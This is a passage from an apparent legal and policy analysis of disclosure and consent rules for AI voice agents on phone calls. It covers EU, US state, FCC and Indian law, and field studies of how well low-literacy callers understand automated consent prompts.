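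The limits on the "obvious" exception help her more. A provider can skip the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. Under the guidelines, that person is an average member of the service's likely audience, so the standard is better for people with little schooling than its wording suggests. The provider must consider how much that audience knows about digital technology and AI, along with social, cultural and linguistic factors.

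Under the guidelines, the exception almost never applies to a public phone line. They limit it to cases where there is "almost no doubt left", and rule it out where the public includes people with lower AI literacy for whom the interaction is less obvious. They also state that people who know AI systems exist may not recognise one in conversation, which fits the listening experiments. Their examples of obvious AI include coding tools for professional developers and assistants for trained staff. An operator might still argue that its AI's voice sounds robotic, and the guidelines count tone of voice as a factor, but a bad mobile connection weakens that argument.

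If the exception does not apply, the farmer must be given a notice, but she may not understand it. The general requirement of clarity means that the notice must be easy for its audience to understand, "including" groups such as children and people with disabilities. The word "including" leaves room for other groups. A provider that knows many of its callers have little schooling would have difficulty justifying an unexplained abbreviation, though it could reply that it had used the Commission's own example word for word.

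The guidelines mention people "with lower literacy" in one place, among the vulnerable people who are likely to need reminders. Providers will probably have to repeat the notice to them, but the duty to adapt it covers only vulnerability due to age or disability. Repeating "AI-powered assistant" won't help someone who did not understand it the first time. The guidelines also recommend simplified wording for people with lower digital literacy, but they give this advice for on-screen text, not for spoken notices.

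The guidelines require notices for children to be in an official language of the country but set no such rule for adults. An official language may also be the wrong one for a migrant farm worker. The best argument for giving the notice in the caller's own language is again the requirement that the audience understand it easily. A service that answers questions in Romanian but plays its notice only in Spanish would have trouble meeting that requirement.

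### American state laws

American states have mostly written narrower rules, each covering a particular use of AI. Federal robocall rules also apply, though they deal mainly with permission to call.

California's bot law has been in force since 2019 but is of little use on the phone. The law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids using a bot "online" to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and so sell something or influence a vote. Disclosing the bot removes the liability. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), a law firm's guide, quotes the law's definition of a bot as an "automated online account", which doesn't seem to describe a voice on a phone line. A later bill to amend the law defines "online" as appearing on a public website or in a web or digital application, according to text published by CalMatters. The bill stalled in committee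 in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

AB 2905, which took effect in January 2025, covers phone calls. Under the California Legislature's *Public Utilities Code section 2874*, a machine that dials numbers may play a recording only after a live human has explained what the call is about and whom it represents, asked whether the person agrees to hear the recording, and disclosed whether it uses an artificial voice. This is probably the best notice in any of these laws for someone with low literacy, because she can ask the human what "artificial voice" means before she agrees to listen.

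California's disclosure rule for AI-generated voices applies to few of the calls that matter here. *Public Utilities Code section 2871*, which dates from 1980, defines the dialling machine by its ability to play a "prerecorded message". A voice agent composes its sentences during the call, so it arguably plays no such message and may fall outside a rule that covers simple recordings. The California Assembly summarised the bill as requiring disclosure in automatic calls with AI-generated voices, which sounds broader than the statute is.

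California's *Public Utilities Code section 2872* applies mainly to cold calls. It exempts calls to customers and others who have an established relationship with the caller, provided the machine does not dial numbers at random or in sequence. Public health agencies may also make recorded calls about public safety without the live announcement.

When a health provider uses generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information, *California AB 3030* (2024) requires a disclaimer. In audio, the patient must hear it at the start and again at the end. The provider must also give clear instructions for reaching a human. The second notice helps a patient who missed the first because she was finding a quiet place to talk, and the instructions let her act on the disclosure by asking for a human.

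AB 3030 does not apply if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the communication. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, a law firm's summary of state laws, describes this exemption as covering written communications, but the clause itself refers to any "communication". On the broader reading, a synthetic voice could deliver an AI-written script that a nurse had approved, without telling the patient that AI was involved. That is defensible if the main worry is wrong medical information, because the nurse has checked the script, but the patient might still believe that the nurse is speaking.

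California also requires state agencies that use generative AI to communicate about services and benefits to include a disclaimer (*Cal. Gov. Code § 11549.66*). Orrick adds that agencies must explain how to reach a human employee. Of California's rules, this one comes closest to covering a public farm line like Bharati.

California's newest disclosure law covers customer service. The governor approved it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. The disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous" and in the medium the chatbot uses, so on a phone call it must be spoken. The law doesn't define "clear and conspicuous"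 for speech.

The law also lets customers of these businesses ask for a person, aloud or through a menu. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. A customer who cannot use the company's website will value access to a person more than the disclosure. However, the law covers only paid services and exempts hospitals' communications about care, including appointment scheduling.

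Under the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2024), people who provided services in regulated occupations had to disclose their use of generative AI aloud at the start of a spoken conversation. *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025) describes two bills that narrowed the law a year later. The law covers AI that simulates human conversation, including by audio, and produces unscripted output with little or no human oversight, so it does not cover a recorded menu.

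In ordinary consumer transactions in Utah, a business now has to disclose the AI only if the customer asks or otherwise prompts it to (Rosenkoetter, 2025, *Utah Enacts Law Requiring Generative Artificial Intelligence Disclosures*). This works for customers who already suspect they are talking to an AI, but those who most need the disclosure have no reason to ask, because they do not know that a computer can hold a conversation.

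People in regulated occupations such as medicine must still disclose their use of AI without being asked in "high-risk" interactions. PlainStamp's *Utah AI Policy Act*, an anonymous compliance guide, defines these as interactions that both collect sensitive personal information and give personal advice on which someone might base a significant decision. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025) requires the notice to be spoken at the start of a spoken interaction. It also protects businesses from enforcement if the AI says, at the outset and throughout, that it is generative AI, an AI assistant or "not human". The phrase "not human" needs no technical vocabulary, and a business could use it with any caller.

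Maine has required disclosure to consumers since September 2025, under a law on transparency in consumer transactions (Future of Privacy Forum, *Enacted AI Legislation Chart*, 2026). From January 2027, Colorado will require it from public conversational AI services, including those that communicate by sound. According to Orrick, these services must disclose at the user's first interaction each day, after every three hours of continuous conversation, and whenever the user asks. Hardly any call to an advice line will last long enough to trigger the three-hour reminder.

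### The rules side by side

The penalties differ even more than the notices. In the EU, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Anyone affected can also complain to the authorities. AB 1609 leaves enforcement to public prosecutors and gives customers no right to sue under it. Under AB 3030, licensed facilities, clinics and physicians face enforcement, according to Emerging Technology Observatory, and Orrick lists no separate fine.

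| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Spoken form | Language | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with an AI, unless obvious | By the first interaction; reminders in riskier cases | Explicit statement; a tone alone is not enough | None named for adults, but the audience must understand it easily | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California bot law | Bot used online to deceive about a sale or vote | No fixed time | Clear and conspicuous | None named | $2,500 per violation |
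| California AB 2905 | Automatically dialled call with a recording | Before the recording | Live human voice | None named | $500 per violation |
| California AB 3030 | Health provider's AI communication about clinical information | Start and end | Spoken disclaimer, plus how to reach a human | None named in the audio rule | Existing enforcement against licence holders |
| California AB 1609 (from 2027) | Large company's chatbot that could mislead a reasonable person | No fixed time | In the medium the chatbot uses | None named | $5,000, then $10,000 |
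| Utah, consumer transactions | Customer asks | When asked | No set form | None named | $2,500 per violation in the 2024 code |
| Utah, regulated occupations | High-risk interaction | Start | Spoken | None named in the timing rule | $2,500 per violation in the 2024 code |

### One reminder call under each law

Suppose a clinic rings a patient who reads very little and shares a phone with her adult son. A synthetic voice reminds her of a blood test on Thursday. It tells her not to eat beforehand and to keep taking her blood pressure tablets. It then offers to change the appointment or answer questions.

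If the clinic is in Portugal, the patient must be told at the start of the call that she is talking to an AI. Since the AI can change her appointment, it is probably acting as an agent and must also name the clinic. If her son answers and hears the notice before passing her the phone, it is safest to repeat it to her. Her low literacy and the health advice are both reasons to remind her later in the call. If she calls the AI "nurse", it should correct her.

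If the Portuguese clinic instead used a recording that the patient could only listen to, Article 50(1) would not apply, because she would not be interacting with the AI. The deep fake rule would require a notice if the recording used a clone of her doctor's voice, and might require one even for an invented voice.

A clinic in California would not need a live person to introduce the call, because it is calling an existing patient, and a voice agent may not count as a recording anyway. AB 3030 should apply, since the call deals with her test and her medicine, so she should hear a disclaimer at the start and end of the call and be told how to reach a person. A call that gave only the date and time of an appointment would have a much weaker connection with clinical information. The bot law doesn't apply because nobody is selling her anything online, and AB 1609 doesn't cover a clinic of ordinary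 size.

In Utah, a clinic's duty to disclose that a caller is an AI could change during the call. While the AI is only reading a patient a date and an instruction not to eat, it collects no sensitive information from her, so the clinic might not have to disclose anything unless she asks. If the AI then asks about dizziness and advises her on her tablets, the call could become a high-risk interaction, for which notice was due at the start. A clinic that lets patients ask open questions should therefore give the notice on every call, because it cannot know in advance what they will say.

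Maine's rule would apply if the reminder counts as part of a consumer transaction, which is easier to argue for a private clinic that bills the patient than for a free public one. Colorado's law probably wouldn't cover the call, because it excludes programs designed mainly for transactional assistance or business operations, and booking patients is close to both.

If a clinic in Lusaka made the same call to a patient in Lusaka, none of these laws would require it to disclose the AI. Whether the patient was told would depend on Zambian law or the clinic's own policy. However, the European Commission treats deployers established in the EU as subject to the rule on deep fakes. A Brussels charity that ran the Zambian service with a local doctor's cloned voice would apparently have to disclose that the voice was artificial, although Article 50(1) would not require anyone to tell the patient that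 she was talking to an AI.

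## When does the law require the caller's permission?

Suppose a clinic's AI calls a patient about a blood test and moves her appointment to Friday. The AI's vendor records the call and keeps the recording to improve its software. Besides telling her she is talking to an AI, the clinic may need her permission to place the call, to record it, to keep or reuse her voice and words, and to act on what she agreed to. Separate laws govern these four permissions, and a "yes" to one does not cover the others.

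### Permission to place the call

The main American law on automated calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991. It forbids calls to mobile phones and home lines in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has given "prior express consent", the call is for an emergency, or an exemption applies. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the law knowingly.

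Congress wrote the law before computers could hold a conversation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the law, applied it to AI in February 2024. Its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), classifies AI voices as artificial "because a person is not speaking them" and makes no exception for AI that does the work of a live agent. The vote was unanimous, according to the FCC, and no commenter had opposed the conclusion.

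The FCC's ruling became slightly less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not follow the agency's reading of the TCPA. A company could now argue in court that a conversational AI is not an artificial voice. That argument would be hard to win, because a federal appeals court had already described "artificial voice" as including human-like sound that an AI generates.

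Consent to a reminder or other informational call can be informal. The FCC has long treated giving a business a phone number as permission for ordinary calls, so a patient who wrote her number on a clinic's form has probably already agreed, perhaps without realising it. Sales calls need written consent, but someone who cannot read or write can still give it, because the FCC has accepted a key press or a voice recording as a signature since 2012.

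These rules cover only outbound calls. When a farmer dials an advice line, the operator needs no permission to answer. Some services in India and Africa ask people to ring and hang up, then call them back so that the conversation is free. The callback would be an outbound call under the TCPA, although a court would probably treat the missed call as a request for it.

In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for marketing by automated calling systems. It has no similar rule for informational calls, so whether a Portuguese clinic needs consent for a reminder call would depend mainly on data protection law.

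### The 2024 proposal

In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules for AI calls. Under the main ones, according to comments by EPIC, an American privacy organisation, a company asking for consent would have to say clearly that the person was agreeing to AI-generated calls. The AI would also have to identify itself as AI at the start of each call. EPIC supports both rules for interactive calls because, it argues, a conversation with generative AI can confuse people and mislead them about their rights. It is less concerned about simple informational messages.

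The first rule would have closed a gap in current law. A patient who gave her number to a clinic ten years ago expected calls from a receptionist, but her consent still seems to cover calls from a machine that asks her questions.

The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. It changed its robocall rules in October 2026. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes changes to opt-outs and bank fraud alerts but no notice about AI.

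### Taking the permission back

The October changes matter a lot to people who cannot read. Previously, anyone could withdraw consent by any reasonable method, and telling the AI "don't ring me again" presumably qualified. Since 25 November 2026, a company may designate one method and ignore requests made any other way, as long as it announces the method clearly on the call. It can choose a spoken or key-press opt-out during the call, a reply to a text message using a set word such as "stop", or a website or phone number.

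A clinic could apparently choose a website as the way to stop its calls, which would leave a patient with a basic phone and little schooling dependent on someone else to use it. In a September draft of its order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the FCC argued that all the permitted methods are simple and easily understood, which is true of pressing a key. Consumer advocates at the National Consumer Law Center supported letting companies name a single method, but only if it was easy and automated.

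Sales calls in an artificial voice must still let the person opt out by speaking or pressing a key. The patient may therefore find it easier to stop these calls than her clinic's reminders.

Another change probably helps her, because a company may now treat a refusal as covering only the kind of informational call that prompted it. Someone who presses a key to stop payment reminders will not also lose fraud alerts or appointment reminders. But she may have to refuse several times, and the company has up to ten business days to comply with each request. The FCC is asking whether to shorten that limit.

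### Political calls without consent

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to let anyone make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones in an artificial voice, including an AI-generated one, without the consent now required (the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026)). Under the proposal, recipients could opt out, and each would get no more than three calls in 30 days.

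The group's arguments are serious. Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the group said AI calls could reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. It also pointed out that the law already allows unsolicited automated political calls to landlines, and argued that the current rules restrict free speech. A voter who cannot read a leaflet, or who speaks little English, might well learn more from a call in her own language.

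Opponents doubted that the limits would protect the person called. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) objected that so many campaigns, committees and non-profits could call that a cap of three calls a month would do little to reduce the total. If the cap applies to each organisation separately, twenty of them could make sixty calls to one phone in a month. Callers would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, so a request made late in a campaign might not take effect until after election day. EPIC added that the term "political calls" has no workable definition.

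Other objections concerned the conversation itself. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice told Swenson that an AI could make false promises about a candidate or give voters incomplete information. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that voters might not know how the AI captured or reused what they said. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

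The FCC could have ruled on the petition from late October. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed it as pending on 20 October, and EPIC still described it as an open request on 30 October. The November elections seem to have passed without a ruling, so political callers still need consent to use an AI voice in calls to mobile phones.

### Permission to record

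American federal law allows recording if one party to the conversation agrees. A clinic is a party to its own calls, so federal law lets it record a patient without the patient's knowledge. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone on the call to agree. California lets people sue for $5,000 per violation, so its law is the one companies worry about.

Consent to recording can be implied. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the state's law to a broker in Georgia that had recorded calls with Californian clients, although Georgia requires only one party's consent. The court explained that a business can comply by announcing the recording at the start of the call, because anyone who then continues has agreed to it. This suits people who understand the announcement, but someone who hears "this call may be recorded for quality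 purposes" in her second language may stay on the line without realizing she has a choice.

AI phone agents raise a harder problem because the company recording the call is often not the one the caller thinks she is speaking to. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer alleges that she called a Domino's and gave her name, address and card details without knowing that ConverseNow, which supplies restaurants with AI that takes phone orders, was intercepting and recording the call. ConverseNow needs her permission if it is a separate company listening in, but if it is merely the restaurant's recording tool, no third party is on the line.

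In August 2025 a federal court in California let a customer's case against ConverseNow proceed. The court asked whether ConverseNow was capable of using the conversations for its own purposes, and the customer had alleged that the company used them to improve its products. The same court took a similar approach in February 2025 in *Ambriz v. Google*, a suit over Google software that companies such as Verizon used on customer service calls. In both rulings the court found only that the customers had a case to argue, not that a company had broken the law. Some other judges in California instead ask whether the vendor actually used the data, which is harder for a customer to show at the outset.

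An operator that rents its voice agent from a vendor should still take these suits seriously. If the vendor can train its software on the calls, an announcement that mentions only the clinic may not cover the vendor's recording.

### Permission to keep and reuse

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what happens to the recording and the transcript. An organisation that relies on consent needs a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes. In *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, Seymour, Coté and Such (2023) explain that people using voice assistants should know at least who is collecting their data and why. They add that consent is not a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance of power, and that it must be as easy to withdraw as to give.

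Several practices that are lawful in the United States would fail this test. Staying on the line after an announcement does not count as consent, because the GDPR does not accept silence or inactivity. An operator that obtained consent through a spoken "yes" on a free call could not require callers to use a website to withdraw it. The rule on imbalance is a problem for advice lines, because their callers are poorly placed to refuse. An operator can reduce this problem by answering callers' questions whether or not they agree to be recorded.

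India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) uses similar terms. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, given by a clear affirmative action, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act's example is a telemedicine app that asks for a user's contact list. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover the list, because the app doesn't need it to provide medical advice. By the same reasoning, a farmer's agreement to get advice about caterpillars would not allow a company to train speech software on her voice. The company would have to name that purpose and ask separately.

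The Indian Act is more specific than the GDPR about language. Organisations must let people choose to receive the notice and the consent request in English or any of the 22 languages in the Eighth Schedule to India's constitution. The list includes Telugu, so a Telugu speaker who reached Bharati in Hindi could ask for a Telugu notice, but it omits Bhojpuri, which has tens of millions of speakers. The right to choose a language does little to help someone who cannot read any of them, and the Act does not expressly require anyone to read the notice aloud. The Rules implementing the Act date from November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to meet most of these duties.

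### Can a caller agree entirely by voice?

Under the GDPR, a caller can consent aloud, since the preamble allows oral statements. If consent is the legal basis for using health data, it must be "explicit", and Seymour and colleagues doubt that Alexa's spoken permissions meet that standard. But in its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, accepts explicit consent by phone. The information must be clear, and the caller must specifically confirm her choice, either aloud or by pressing a key.

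Giving the notice by voice is harder. The GDPR requires the information in writing "or by other means", and allows it to be given orally when the person asks. European regulators' 2018 guidelines on transparency suggest giving the essentials during the call and the rest by email or a link, which is no use to a patient with a keypad phone. Under the same guidelines, people who have trouble with written information must be able to replay a recorded notice. A free number that plays the full notice is probably the closest an operator could come to meeting both the law's requirements and the patient's needs.

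India's Act and Rules do not mention spoken notices, but they don't rule them out. The Rules require a notice that makes sense by itself, itemises the data and the purposes, links to a website or app for withdrawing consent and making complaints, and describes any other means of doing so. The drafters evidently had a screen in mind, and operators cannot be sure how many of these requirements they can meet by phone until the new Data Protection Board or a court considers a voice-only service.

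Under both laws, the operator must prove that it obtained consent. A useful record would include the exact notice the operator played, its language and version, the time, and the person's answer. A database entry that reads "consent: yes" proves very little, particularly when a language model may have reworded the question. An audio clip is better evidence, but it requires recording the person, so in California an operator should announce the recording before it captures the "yes". A key press avoids storing the person's voice, but on a shared phone the operator can't tell who pressed the key.

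### When consent is not the basis

An operator often doesn't need consent to use personal data. Seymour and colleagues note that consent is one of six legal grounds for using it under the GDPR. Others include carrying out a contract and an organisation's legitimate interests, such as preventing fraud. A private clinic can book a patient's appointment under its contract with her, and a ministry can usually run a farm line as a public task. India's Act lets organisations use data that a person volunteers for a particular purpose, unless she objects. It also lets the state use data to provide benefits and services. Bharati could probably answer a farmer's question on either ground.

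In those cases the operator should explain what it does with the data but should not ask for permission. If a clinic has to keep a note of the call whatever the patient says, asking "May we keep a note?" offers her a choice she doesn't have. It may also lead her to think less carefully about questions where she does have a choice. The experts Seymour and colleagues consulted, from universities, industry and public bodies, also favoured keeping consent decisions to a minimum. The clearest case for a separate question is reusing the recording to train commercial software, because the patient doesn't need this reuse and can refuse it without losing anything.

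### Acting on what she agreed

A caller's permission to keep a record of what she says does not authorise the clinic to move her appointment, let alone charge her for one. The operator relies mostly on contract law for that authority, and contract law has never required most everyday agreements to be in writing. American law also recognises contracts that a person makes with an automated system. A spoken "yes" to an appointment on Friday at ten is therefore normally enough, provided it is clear what she agreed to.

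Lawmakers have been more cautious about sales. EU countries may provide that a consumer who agrees to buy something by phone is not bound until she has signed the offer or sent her written consent. In the United States, when a law entitles consumers to written information, a company generally cannot give them a recording of a conversation instead. These rules protect a farmer who hastily says yes to a seed salesman. But if she cannot read the confirmation, she either signs it on trust or finds a relative to read it to her.

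An adult who cannot read is still as entitled as any other to decide for herself. Under India's Contract Act of 1872, people can enter a contract if they are of age, of sound mind and not disqualified by another law, regardless of schooling. An operator that insisted on a husband's or son's approval because a woman could not read would be denying her that right.

A caller's literacy can still affect whether an agreement binds her. In *Thoroughgood's Case* (England, 1580s), a landowner who could not read sealed a deed after a bystander told him that it only released a tenant from unpaid rent. The deed actually gave up his claim to the land, and the court held that it was not his. Indian courts have gone further for some women who live in seclusion or cannot read, requiring whoever relies on a document to prove that the woman understood it. A voice agent that sums up an operator's terms is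 in much the same position as the bystander. If it leaves out a term about sharing recordings, the operator will struggle to show that the caller agreed to that term.

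## Do people understand what they agree to over the phone?

A recording of a caller's "yes" proves that she agreed without showing what she thought she was agreeing to. Some of the most direct evidence comes from automated health surveys, in which strangers must give permission before they are asked about smoking or drinking. One group of researchers checked what those strangers had understood.

### Five ways of asking

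*Remote consent approaches for mobile phone surveys of non-communicable disease risk factors* (Ali, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2022) tested five ways of asking for consent to an interactive voice response (IVR) survey in Colombia and Uganda. An automated system dialled random mobile numbers and asked about tobacco, alcohol, diet, exercise and medical screening. The survey was in Spanish in Colombia, and people in Uganda could choose Luganda, Luo, Runyakitara or English. The calls were free for participants, and those who finished received a little phone credit. The system made 297,989 calls to get 1,889 completed surveys in Colombia, and 129,187 calls to get 1,890 in Uganda.

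The system assigned people at random to one of five consent designs. The first used the introduction from an earlier study and offered two keys, 1 to take part and 3 to refuse. The other four used a new introduction that the researchers wrote after interviewing experts and members of the public. One kept both keys, one offered only a key to agree (opt-in), and one offered only a key to refuse (opt-out). The last offered no key and told people that completing the survey meant they agreed to take part (implied consent).

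The survey also included a question about its own purpose. People could answer that the survey was meant to find out more about hospital services, to find out more about community health, or to help create a new medicine, or they could choose "don't know". The correct answer was community health, as the introduction had stated.

About 68% of the Colombians and 37% of the Ugandans who completed the survey answered correctly. That share did not differ significantly among the five designs in either country, so neither the new wording nor the choice of keys seems to have helped much.

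Schooling mattered far more, at least in Uganda. The share who answered correctly was 17% among Ugandans with no schooling, 27% among those with primary education, 43% with secondary and 54% with tertiary. After adjustment for age, sex and place of residence, Ugandans with tertiary education were about three times as likely to answer correctly as those with none. In Colombia the share rose from 50% to 74%, but the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. That may only be because the comparison group, Colombians with no schooling, included just 20 people who answered the question.

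Language may have added to the difficulty. In Uganda, 58% of those who took the survey in English knew its purpose, compared with 29% of those who took it in Luganda. The survey offered four of the country's roughly 43 languages, and Ali and colleagues suspect that some people chose one they knew but had not grown up speaking.

### How many were guessing?

Even 17% may overstate how many Ugandans without schooling knew what the survey was for. Of the 267 in this group, 156 said they didn't know. The other 111 chose one of the three purposes, and 46 of them were right. If all 111 had picked at random, about 37 would have been right on average, and 46 or more would have been right roughly one time in twenty.

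A simple correction gives an idea of how many really knew. Suppose that *k* people knew the purpose and the rest of the 111 guessed evenly among the three answers. Then:

*k* + (111 − *k*) / 3 = 46

This gives a *k* of about 14, or 5% of the 267. The same calculation gives about 42% for Ugandans with tertiary education. The assumption is crude, because people rarely guess evenly and some of the wrong answers were close to the right one. Of the 65 unschooled people who chose a wrong purpose, 42 chose hospital services, so they may at least have understood that the survey was about health.

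The 156 "don't know" answers are perhaps more troubling than the guesses. These respondents had gone through the consent step and completed the survey, and they were aware that they didn't know its purpose.

Understanding also depended on when people were asked. In Colombia, 54% of those asked soon after the consent step were right, compared with 79% of those asked near the end. In Uganda the figures were 32% and 42%. By the end, people had answered a series of questions about cigarettes and vegetables, which gave them a good clue to the answer. Ali and colleagues reasonably see this as evidence that understanding develops over the course of a survey. But people gave their permission at the start, so the lower figures are closer to what they knew when they agreed.

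The trial measured understanding with a single question about purpose, so it didn't test whether people knew that they could stop, who would keep their answers or what might go wrong. The figures also cover only people who completed the survey, not those who were confused by the introduction and hung up, so understanding among everyone who heard it was probably lower. The samples were also younger, better educated and more urban than the two populations.

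The Ugandan results by sex are unreliable. Ali and colleagues report that men understood better than women, 38% against 32%. But their table of participants has about 1,500 women and 370 men, while their table of answers has about 1,500 men and 370 women, so the labels in one of them seem to be swapped. Men outnumbered women in other automated surveys in Uganda, which suggests the error is in the table of participants, but this is only a guess.

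### Fewer refusals, no better understanding

The designs did change how many people refused:

| Consent design | Colombia: refused or broke off | Colombia: cooperation | Uganda: refused or broke off | Uganda: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old introduction, both keys | 0.52% | 52% | 0.59% | 61% |
| New introduction, both keys | 0.47% | 52% | 0.48% | 64% |
| New introduction, opt-in key | 0.42% | 52% | 0.36% | 71% |
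| New introduction, opt-out key | 0.71% | 39% | 0.38% | 69% |
| New introduction, implied consent | 0.48% | 49% | 0.23% | 73% |

The refusal rates are very low because refusals are divided by everyone the system tried to reach, including an estimated number of eligible people who never answered. The cooperation rate is the share of people reached who completed the survey.

In Uganda, the refusal rate was 0.59% for the old introduction with both keys, 0.48% for the new introduction with both keys, and 0.23% for implied consent, so some of the drop came with the new introduction. Among people the system counted as reached, about 23% refused or broke off under the original design and about 10% under implied consent. But people who heard the implied-consent version were not significantly better at naming the survey's purpose.

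Implied consent did not bring in more participants. The share of people who answered all or part of the survey was 2.00% under the original design and 1.96% under implied consent. The share of people the system counted as reached fell by about as much as refusals did. Perhaps reluctant people who had no key to press hung up early, so the system never recorded a refusal. The published rates can't confirm this, but they give operators reason to doubt that a low refusal rate means people are content.

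In Colombia, cooperation fell to 39% with the opt-out version. Ali and colleagues suggest that the country's strict data protection rules, which require people to agree actively, reflect and reinforce a dislike of consent by default. Another possibility is that when a recording offers only one key, and that key means "no", some people may press it because they expect to have to press something. Neither explanation is certain, because Ugandans showed no such pattern and the two countries used different phone platforms.

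Before the trial, Mwaka, Nakigudde and colleagues (2019) interviewed 14 Ugandan researchers, ethicists, officials and survey specialists for *Consent for mobile phone surveys of non-communicable disease risk factors*. Most preferred a key press to implied consent. One argued that Ugandans follow positive instructions better than negative ones, so "press 1 if you like to participate" would work better than "press 3" to refuse. The trial gives this argument little support, since the opt-in and opt-out versions had nearly the same refusal rates in Uganda and did not differ significantly in understanding. A better reason to prefer opt-in is that pressing a key to agree gives at least some evidence that the person made a decision.

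The interviewees also pointed out that someone may say she understands while her face shows that she doesn't, and the person asking for consent by phone can't see it. They suggested explaining the survey in one call and ringing back after the person has had time to think. They also doubted that people would believe a promise of anonymity, because Ugandan phone numbers are linked to national identity cards. However, the interviewees were all experts describing the public, not ordinary people who had just received such a call.

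### Silence, keys and hanging up

An automated system counts a key press as a decision, but many people may be unable to respond that way. For *Acceptability and Use of Interactive Voice Response Mobile Phone Surveys*, Ssemugabo, Rutebemberwa and colleagues (2019) had 43 adults in eastern Uganda try an IVR survey and then discuss it. Most said that people in their area don't know how to use mobile phones beyond answering and ending calls. One woman understood the instructions, but some of her phone's buttons didn't work. People who can't use the keypad may have no way to agree and may be able to refuse only by hanging up.

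Tweheyo, Gibson and colleagues had call centre staff ring Ugandans who had not completed an automated survey and ask why (*Exploring barriers to IVR surveys and the effectiveness of human follow-up calls*, 2025). Among 773 people who had picked up but dropped out, 43% said they had been too busy and a quarter said they had not understood the instructions. Both groups would have appeared in a log of the original calls as people who dropped out.

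Silence is hard to interpret, as in one study from rural Pakistan. *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* (Avdeenko, Gaertner and colleagues, 2023) compared human interviewers with robocalls in a survey of about 12,000 people who had received help from two charities. Of those who picked up a call from a human, 96.5% consented. The consent rate for robocalls was 88.8 percentage points lower.

When human interviewers later asked people about the robocalls, only 23% of those who remembered one said they had not continued with it, even though the consent rate was below 10%. Avdeenko and colleagues think many people stayed on the line but never typed in their consent. If so, some of them may have believed they were taking part, while others may have listened without wanting to answer. The system would have recorded no response from either group.

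The people who admitted dropping out gave other reasons. About half had been busy, 18% were afraid of losing phone credit, and 16% didn't trust robocalls. Fewer than 2% said they couldn't use the keypad, but the researchers only asked people who said they had dropped out, so they would have missed anyone who thought staying on the line was enough.

When a human asked, 96.5% of people said yes, but this is weak evidence of good consent. They had already agreed to an earlier interview and knew the charities as a source of help. The interviewers earned money only for completed interviews and rang some people up to eight times. People in that position may agree because they are willing, or because refusing feels risky or rude.

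Elsewhere, people have readily refused human callers. Pariyo, Meghani and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of the Data Collection Method on Mobile Phone Survey Participation*, compared human and automated calls to random numbers in Bangladesh and Tanzania. Human callers recorded 572 refusals and 377 full or partial interviews in Bangladesh, and 67 refusals and 376 interviews in Tanzania. Nobody in either country hung up on a human caller partway through. In the automated survey, more people disconnected than refused (165 against 120 in Bangladesh and 82 against 32 in Tanzania).

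A voice agent could handle consent better than a keypad because it can ask a silent caller whether she wants to go on, and it lets her say no in words. But if people find it harder to hang up on a conversational voice than on a recording, more of them might agree reluctantly.

### When a person asks first

A human could explain the service and get consent, then hand the call to a machine. Several studies have tried this with surveys, and many people dropped out soon after the handover.

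Greenleaf, Gadiaga and colleagues (2020), in *Automated and Interviewer-Administered Mobile Phone Surveys in Burkina Faso*, called 1,766 women who had agreed in an earlier household survey to be contacted again by phone. About 30% of women in the country could read. An interviewer conducted the whole survey with half the sample. For the other half, an interviewer obtained consent, explained how to answer with the keypad, and transferred the woman to a recording, which began with a practice question.

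Of the 462 women who consented to a survey with a human throughout, 17 broke off before answering half the questions, compared with 205 of the 380 who consented and then got the recording. Schooling mattered again. Among women assigned to the recording, 12% of those who had never been to school completed the survey, compared with 28% of those with secondary education or more.

The Ugandan follow-up calls had a similar result. People first discussed their doubts with a human, who had a list of answers to common questions, such as how the survey had got their number. Of the 1,000 people in this group, 87% then agreed to try the automated survey again. When it rang them five minutes later, 449 completed it and 422 broke off.

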